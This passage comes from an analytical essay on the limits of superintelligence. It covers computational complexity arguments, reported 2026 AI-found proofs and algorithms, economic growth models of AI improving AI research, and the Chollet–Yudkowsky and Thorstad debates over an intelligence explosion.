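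This delay matters little when a task splits into independent parts. A single processor adds a million numbers in about a million steps, but enough processors, each adding one pair at a time, can do it in about 20 rounds. Extra processors do not help when each step depends on the result of the one before, as in Sandberg's example of calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another.

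### How far above people the limits lie

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how much faster thought could run on existing hardware than in a brain. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If reproducing the effect of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, then a billion switches a second allow a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the rate of the fastest neurons. At that speed, a year of human thought would take about 53 minutes.

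Yudkowsky and Soares intend this as a lower bound on what is physically possible, and do not claim to know how many transistors would simulate a neuron. They also leave out the computation that decides whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential steps. The estimate's weakness is that it describes a purpose-built circuit nobody has designed. Current language models move huge numbers of parameters in and out of memory for each piece of text, and typically write tens of times faster than people speak. Still, the calculation makes it hard to argue that brains are close to the maximum speed of thought.

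Speed is only one part of intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) adapts Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog to argue that such a dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech, but would manage it if someone made it fast enough. Both can be right, because speed can make a working method practical but can't supply a missing one.

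Magnus Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, argues from physical limits that present growth has to end fairly soon. He quotes Lloyd's calculation that computers doubling in performance every two years would take 250 years to close the gap of 40 orders of magnitude between them and the most powerful one-kilogram computer that physics allows. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman give any civilisation at most 600 years of such doubling, even if it spreads through space at the speed of light. Vinding expects engineering and economics to end the trend much earlier. That is likely, but we can infer little about the next decade from a limit centuries away. Sandberg fitted curves that eventually level off to past data on computing per dollar, and the median curve still had about 20 orders of magnitude to rise before levelling off.

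The limits rule out unbounded intelligence, and they also rule out brute force as a general method. In a year, a gigawatt data centre at the Landauer limit could erase about 10<sup>37</sup> bits, or 2<sup>123</sup>. Even if testing each possibility took only one erasure, it could try every combination of only about 123 yes-or-no choices. Lloyd's one-kilogram machine could do the same for about 193 choices in that time, only 70 more. To handle larger problems, a machine has to avoid checking most of the possibilities.

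### How running time grows

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, n, which might be the number of cities on a route or the number of switches to set. The table shows how long a computer that takes a billion steps a second would need at three rates of growth.

| Steps needed | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
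| n<sup>2</sup> | 0.4 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| n<sup>3</sup> | 8 microseconds | 125 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 1 millisecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

The first two rates are polynomial (n is raised to a fixed power), and the third is exponential. A computer a million times faster could handle an input 1,000 times as large at the first rate and 100 times as large at the second. At the exponential rate, it could handle only about 20 more items.

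P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find the solution quickly. The standard example is 3-SAT, which starts with a set of statements that can each be true or false and a list of conditions, called clauses, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". Each clause involves three of the statements, and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false meets every clause. Checking one choice is easy, but n statements allow 2<sup>n</sup> choices.

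Every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in polynomial time, which makes 3-SAT "NP-complete". A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

No algorithm can solve an undecidable problem, however long it runs. The classic example is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which also makes AIXI impossible to compute. Suppose a program H could always determine this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. D would stop when run on its own text if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

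### Walsh's argument

Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, argues that complexity may be one of the fundamental limits on machine intelligence. If AI systems run on ordinary computers whose speed doubles every year, and a task with n items takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, the largest task within reach grows by one item a year. Some algorithms are worse than exponential. Trying every order of n items takes 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n steps, so going from 50 items to 51 takes 51 times as much computing, or nearly six years of doubling. No increase in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable.

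He admits that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI often relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But heuristics have limits too, and he concludes that there will be classes of problems that a superhuman intelligence cannot solve well, even approximately. Johan Håstad's *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) supports him. If every clause in a 3-SAT problem involves three different statements, setting each statement to true or false at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even when all the clauses can be satisfied together.

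Walsh argued against the idea of runaway growth in intelligence, but in 2016 he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. He saw no reason to think that human intelligence is at or near the limit, or that the limit is far above it.

Yampolskiy agrees that undecidable problems will stay undecidable but replies that a machine does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent. His suggestion that switching to quantum computers would avoid many of the limits is too optimistic. Quantum computers give enormous speed-ups on some problems, but the best general quantum search still takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps where an ordinary search takes 2<sup>n</sup>, so it only doubles the number of items, n, that a search can handle in a given number of steps.

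### Gwern's reply

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, was answering similar arguments by the technologist Ramez Naam and by Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer. To show what such arguments assume, he fills in the missing steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes such as NP-complete problems.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
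3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

It would follow that each superhuman AI changes little. Gwern's version of the argument also includes the claim that all of them together change little. He thinks the reasoning is valid but that every premise is doubtful or false.

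He objects to the first premise because the theorems cover only algorithms that find the exact best answer to every possible case, which real tasks rarely demand. Travelling Salesman, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem, yet people have found the exact best route for a case with 85,900 places. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Gwern also cites a program that took 14.5 seconds to find a plan for scheduling satellites, after turning the task into a satisfiability problem (the general form of 3-SAT) with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. The trillions of years in the table apply to the worst cases, while the cases solved here had structure that made most possibilities irrelevant.

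An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines on the floor, and a self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Gwern adds that computers can take on tasks that no person would attempt, such as using a photograph's pixels to work out where it was taken.

These examples also answer the second premise. On the third, Gwern notes that complexity theory leaves out constant factors by design. Two programs whose running times grow at the same rate can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude because of better code or specialised chips, and a powerful agent can acquire more computers. He thinks such gains would let it handle inputs several times larger.

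That is true of polynomial problems but not of exponential ones. On a problem that really takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, going from 50 items to 100 needs a computer 10<sup>15</sup> times as fast. Where the worst case is also the typical case, constant factors barely help, so Gwern's argument depends mainly on his reply to the first premise. He answers the fourth and fifth premises by arguing that small advantages can decide contests and build up over time.

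Gwern also uses Myhrvold's own examples against him. Myhrvold argued that some mathematics will always be too hard for computers, and named chess and Go as their greatest successes. But Go on ever larger boards is at least as hard as the problems in NP, and machines beat every human at Go without playing perfectly. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who points out that a proof of P ≠ NP would restrict brains as much as computers. A machine would surpass people by using better imperfect methods than theirs.

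The theorems limit what anyone can guarantee, but they do not show how agents compare within those limits. Walsh is right that some problems will defeat a superintelligence, but this is no reason to expect it to do only slightly better than people on the rest.

### What more computing has bought

Measurements of progress support the sceptics better than the theorems do. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso collected historical data on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields. But steady improvement required exponentially more computing power, which had to be multiplied again for each further gain of the same size.

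Each extra move a chess program looks ahead multiplies the computation it needs, which is also why AIXI's planning needs so much. If machine intelligence in general followed this pattern, exponential growth in computing would produce only steady growth in ability.

The pattern describes the methods people were using at the time, and a better method can break it. AlphaFold raised the accuracy of protein prediction far more than the earlier trend suggested. Sandberg gives an older example, the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It cut the work from about n<sup>2</sup> steps to about n log n, or from a trillion to some 20 million for a million data points, and made online video and audio feasible. He cites estimates that better algorithms have contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Nobody can say how many such discoveries remain, but a superintelligence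 would presumably find them sooner than people do.

### The proofs of 2026

Searching for a mathematical proof is the kind of problem that complexity theory treats as hard. A computer can check a proposed proof quickly, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. The first version of Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines. If each line of that later version had only two possible continuations, there would be 2<sup>76,000</sup> candidates, and no physical computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

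Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof anyway, because the problem had structure they could exploit. The same holds for OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. That proof, which Genewein and colleagues list among the year's AI results, shows that a solution can "blow up" in finite time, meaning that some quantity in the flow grows without limit. Both proofs are evidence against using worst-case theorems to predict what AI will fail to do. But neither reduces the computing needed for the underlying calculations, such as simulating the air around a wing.

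Another result on that list is a limit on quantum computers, established in 2026 when an AI-assisted proof in Lean settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, on problems with no structure to exploit, quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones except on a small share of inputs. This weakens Yampolskiy's hope that quantum hardware would get around Walsh's argument.

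### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption in complexity theory that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under ETH, 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. Hundreds of papers had used it to show that other problems have no fast algorithm.

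OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered. Both companies' algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. ETH is false, although Genewein and colleagues still called the results candidate refutations. Both companies formalized their proofs in Lean. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider checked that the statement OpenAI had verified in Lean expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and mathematician John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a further simplification a month later.

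Ruhollah Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how the algorithm reaches its new running time of 2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>, where the O allows for a constant factor. The algorithm turns the counting problem into a huge sum over many tables, in which every pair of tables has to agree on a shared string of bits. It rewrites these agreement tests as a sum of simpler terms, some positive and some negative, that cancel to leave the exact answer. It then works out each term in an order that takes little computation, merges tables into groups and repeats the procedure on the groups.

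Each such level squares the number of tables and divides the exponent by about √2. If we start with two tables, L levels cover 2<sup>2<sup>L</sup></sup> tables and divide the exponent by about √(2<sup>L</sup>), the square root of the base-2 logarithm of the number of tables. This is why √log n appears in the running time.

The refutation does not show that P equals NP, because the new exponent is only slightly smaller than n. For a formula with a million variables, trying every combination of values takes 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> steps. If the unknown constant is 1, the new exponent reduces that to about 2<sup>967,000</sup>. A polynomial algorithm that took n<sup>3</sup> steps would need about 2<sup>60</sup>.

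Other NP problems do not automatically benefit either. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow points out that the result gives nothing new for Travelling Salesman, whose best exact algorithms take roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps for n cities. A natural translation into 3-SAT has one variable for each city in each position on the route, so 50 cities become at least 2,500 variables, and the saving in the exponent is too small to offset that increase. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a 3-SAT algorithm far faster than the new ones.

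Most of the old conclusions about other problems still follow, with slightly smaller exponents, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 replaces ETH, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They prove this hypothesis equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with that claim. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree about whether the replacement is a reasonable assumption.

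Some conclusions did change. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an algorithm for dividing a network into separate, fully connected groups by adding or removing as few links as possible. ETH implied that no algorithm this fast could exist.

Neither algorithm helps anyone solve a real problem yet. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin calculates that the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods only above 2<sup>33,858</sup> clauses. He improved the algorithm with Claude's help and lowered the figure to about 2<sup>420</sup>, but the observable universe contains only around 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates the threshold at 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> variables. He also proves that no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can beat the older methods below about 2<sup>6,000</sup>. Szeider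 found that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. Lloyd's ultimate one-kilogram computer could store about 2<sup>103</sup> bits, too few to hold an input large enough for either algorithm to help.

Gwern had listed the failure of an unproved hardness conjecture among the ways around a complexity barrier, but ranked it as the least important in practice. So far he has been right on both counts. The refutation is strong evidence that AI can find methods that a generation of specialists missed, but it has not made any real 3-SAT problem easier.

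### Cryptography

Cryptography is a stricter test of Gwern's reply, because its designers choose problems that are hard in typical cases. Approximation does not help either, since an almost correct key does not work. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that people working with AI coding agents raised the public factoring record from 829 bits to 862 and then 896 in September 2026. The agents adapted existing software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. These gains came from constant factors and extra resources, the two things Gwern cites in his reply to the third premise, and they made the record number 8% longer. By the usual formula for the best known public method, factoring an 896-bit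 number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Factoring the 2,048-bit numbers that protect much online finance would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one.

A better method could change that, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld the details. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

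Those standards rely on different problems, about grids of points called lattices. Here too, an internal Claude model had found a new attack, which Anthropic published on 30 November. The attack needs a quantum computer and solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) concluded that the attack does not break the standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

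## Whether AI that improves AI would speed up or slow down

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and AI now finds algorithms that specialists missed. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on this kind of feedback. He assumed that people will build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual activity, and that designing machines is one of those activities. Each machine could then design a better one, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may not, if improvements become harder to find or if something other than intelligence holds the research back. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none is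 more than about 21% better than the first. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers added the missing premise that a gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.

METR (2026) notes that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean growth that needs no people or growth that is faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues look instead for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case where ability would become infinite in a finite time.

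### The growth model

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. It relates the speed of progress to the research effort and to the progress already made. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a version of it to AI, which in simplified form is:

dA/dt = θ · A<sup>φ</sup> · R<sup>λ</sup>

- A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing.
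- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research effort.
- φ sets how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.
- λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress.
- θ is a constant.

Algorithms can become much more efficient. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to match the prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

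Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, θ · A<sup>φ−1</sup> · R<sup>λ</sup>. With φ below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so research effort must keep growing to keep the rate constant. The returns to research are λ/(1 − φ), which is how many times A doubles for each doubling of effort when growth is steady.

Once AI does all the research, research effort grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>φ+λ−1</sup>. Progress speeds up if φ + λ is greater than 1, which is the same as the returns to research being greater than 1, and slows down if the returns are less than 1.

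If λ is 1 and φ is 0.2, the returns are 1.25, and each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. An unlimited number of doublings would then take 1 + 0.87 + 0.87<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/0.13, or about 7.7, times as long as the first. If φ is −0.2 instead, the returns are 0.83, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Efficiency keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. The table shows the total time needed if the first doubling takes six months.

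| Doublings | Total gain in efficiency | Each takes 13% less time | Each takes 15% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 2.9 years | 10 years |
| 20 | million-fold | 3.6 years | 51 years |
| 30 | billion-fold | 3.8 years | 217 years |

In the accelerating case, the hundredth doubling would take 16 seconds, and A would become infinite after about three years and ten months. No real software can do that, because any given task needs some minimum amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If it already uses half of the chip's capacity, its efficiency can only double once more. If AI software as a whole could become at most 1,000 times more efficient, the accelerating case would stop after ten doublings, in just under three years. The slowing case would reach the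 same limit seven years later. In practice, both would probably slow down well before the limit, as the remaining improvements became smaller and harder to find.

Progress can also stop early because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use half the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 1,000. The total still falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI is likely to be much better at some parts of AI research than at others.

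### Estimates of the returns

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from computer chips. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found falling research productivity everywhere they looked. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a challenge to this finding from Fort and co-authors. They studied more than four decades of data on American firms and found that, if anything, firms get more ideas per dollar of research than before.

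Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, their chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than people often assume. Chip density doubled about every two years, or some 20 times over four decades, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings. The returns to research were therefore about 5, far above 1. The falling productivity shows that φ is below 1, so a team of fixed size could not have kept up the pace. But if denser chips had automatically supplied proportionately more researchers, progress would have accelerated.

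The figure for chips can't be assumed to apply to AI software. Whitfill and Wu report that a survey of research on software found returns above 1 possible, though the evidence was imperfect and mixed. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automated AI research. Later that year, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also of Forethought, estimated the returns at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60% likely that the feedback would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. These figures depend heavily on judgement, and the range of returns covers both rapid acceleration and a quick fade.

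Cunningham and colleagues estimated the returns to research effort by comparing its growth with that of algorithmic efficiency. Both had roughly tripled every year, with effort measured by staff numbers and computing for experiments. This puts the returns at about 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. But the published estimates of efficiency growth that they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year. If effort tripled every year, the returns could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1.

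People still do part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also asked how much a more capable model adds to research effort. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the returns are 1, progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

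This conclusion rests on estimates that could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, which would put progress further below the threshold. But if efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and 9% is enough. Two of the paper's authors write in METR's note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

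*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that a single measure of progress combines. More efficient AI does more research with the same computing power, while more capable AI takes over tasks that previously only people could do. If people have to do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast. Further gains in efficiency then don't speed up research until AI can also do some of the remaining tenth.

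### The compute bottleneck

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If a million AI researchers share the computing power that a thousand used before, most may spend their time waiting for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, for example by identifying the most promising ones in advance.

Economists express this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

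R = [γ · K<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ) · L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here K is computing for research, L is the amount of thinking that people and AI put in, and γ is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computing and thinking can replace each other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K<sup>γ</sup> · L<sup>1−γ</sup>. The next table shows how much research effort rises when the amount of thinking grows and computing stays fixed, with equal weights on both.

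| σ | Thinking grows 1,000-fold | Thinking grows a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 250,000-fold |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more thinking cannot raise, so an explosion would require φ to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is still φ + λ > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, which is harder to meet because part of the research effort comes from computing that does not grow.

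Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, this suggests that computing and thinking can easily replace each other. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 when calculated by simulation. On that estimate, a shortage of computing would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

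They then assumed that what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, since ideas for large models may need tests on models nearly as large. Each such experiment takes more computing as models grow. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 by simulation. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

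The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used one-third as much computing for research as for training every year. Training computing therefore appears on both sides of the equation for near-frontier experiments, so the equation's very close fit is weak evidence. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the estimates, but both could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

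A more capable researcher might also learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model but keep the ability fixed, so it doesn't affect their conditions for an intelligence explosion. If AI kept getting better at predicting a large model's behavior from tests on small ones, the bottleneck would keep easing.

Training computing can be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithms brought larger gains in large models than in small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training computing, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With A and T both at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until developers also have more computing. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large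 models because they expected to have more computing every year, which would make this less of an obstacle.

Computing power need not stay fixed for long. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish feedback through software, through better chip designs and through the production of more chips. More capable AI also earns money that pays for more computing power. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combined research and economic feedback in a simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of research in other sectors automated, simulated growth became infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not change this if automation spread fast enough. But the result depends heavily on that condition, and factories and power stations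 take longer to build than a new version of a program.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet made a more general argument against an explosion in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. A gifted person ten thousand years ago could not read, probably knew fewer than 5,000 words and had little to apply the gift to. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more output from the whole line. Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power, and that it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI smarter than a person. He therefore did not expect that AI to build a smarter one by itself.

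He also pointed out that recursive improvement is common. Better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, and scientific knowledge helps people do more science. He argued that such systems do not improve explosively because other parts become bottlenecks, so they tend to improve linearly, or to rise and then level off. In his view, physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

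Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He agreed that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but saw no reason it should need enough to make progress slow. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, started with no human games and surpassed the best players after three days of playing against itself. He also argued that differences between people don't show how far intelligence can go, since all human brains have nearly the same design. The smartest chimpanzees cannot build rockets, but that did not stop humans from reaching the Moon. He countered the argument from civilisation with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves online.

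Yudkowsky is right that needing an environment does not by itself imply slow progress. But his example, AlphaGo Zero, favors his case because a computer can simulate everything that matters in Go. AI software experiments also run on computers, but they use a lot of computing, and some improvements need new data from outside. Chollet's argument about surroundings is therefore strongest when it is about compute or data. Yudkowsky accepted a partial bottleneck of this kind, guessing that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had the same computers, progress might be 50 times faster. That is close to the table's 32-fold gain at σ = 1.

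The two also disagreed about what history shows. Yudkowsky called Chollet's claim of linear progress false because the world economy has grown exponentially. But the economy's workforce and capital have grown too, and in the growth model, steady exponential growth is the boundary case between acceleration and slowdown. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hold back a single unified AI. The comparison also depends on the units used. Chollet was judging the importance of discoveries, and by that standard a growing number of scientists may produce only steady progress. Progress in the growth model is measured in doublings of algorithmic efficiency, which have come quickly.

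More recent sceptics accept more of the feedback argument than Chollet did. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI but does not expect a fast takeoff. Ramez Naam gives a sceptic's case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam's position is that an explosion is not imminent.

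### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Such an increase would require very fast, sustained growth. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its defenders have not provided. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can delay an entire process, and that physical limits eventually stop growth in hardware. He adds that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance.

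Chalmers's premise of proportionate gains would produce an explosion, but Thorstad sees too little support for it. He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's argument that progress depends on the effort applied to a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Growth accelerates if AI supplies more and more effort against roughly constant resistance, but Thorstad asks why anyone should expect the resistance to stay roughly constant.

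In the growth model, progress can accelerate even as resistance rises, as long as the returns to research stay above 1. The growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore does not by itself rule out an explosion. The argument from linear gains depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings rise roughly linearly with exponential growth in computing, but every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

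Thorstad's demand for evidence has also lost some of its force, since AI now measurably speeds up AI research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate, made with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But Thorstad was questioning sustained growth, and his objection is still a good one against anyone who treats a speed-up over one or two years as proof that acceleration will continue through many more doublings.

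### From an explosion to the maximum

An intelligence explosion could end far below the maximum and still produce something far more capable than today's AI. If the past trend in the Epoch index held, a 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency would add about 45 points. That is nearly three times the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody knows whether 45 points would be enough for superintelligence, because the index measures performance on benchmarks and does not compare models with large groups of experts working for years.

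The gain may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will accelerate first at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. That could speed up the search for better algorithms without bringing the same progress in areas where feedback is slow or data are scarce. AI could then double in efficiency several times in quick succession and still fall short of experts in many fields, in which case it would not count as a superintelligence.

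Maximal intelligence is further away still. Even perfectly efficient software would only be the best program for the available chips. No computer can run AIXI, so no number of doublings leads to it. In the growth model, A can become infinite because the formula has no ceiling. With any ceiling added, A stays finite.

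## How fast AI is advancing and what could stop it

A superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, but it could do that while remaining far below the maximum possible intelligence. How soon anyone could build one depends on how fast AI is improving and how long that improvement can continue.

### Growth in effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. Ten more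 years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. For each copy of an AI model that companies can run today, they could then run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

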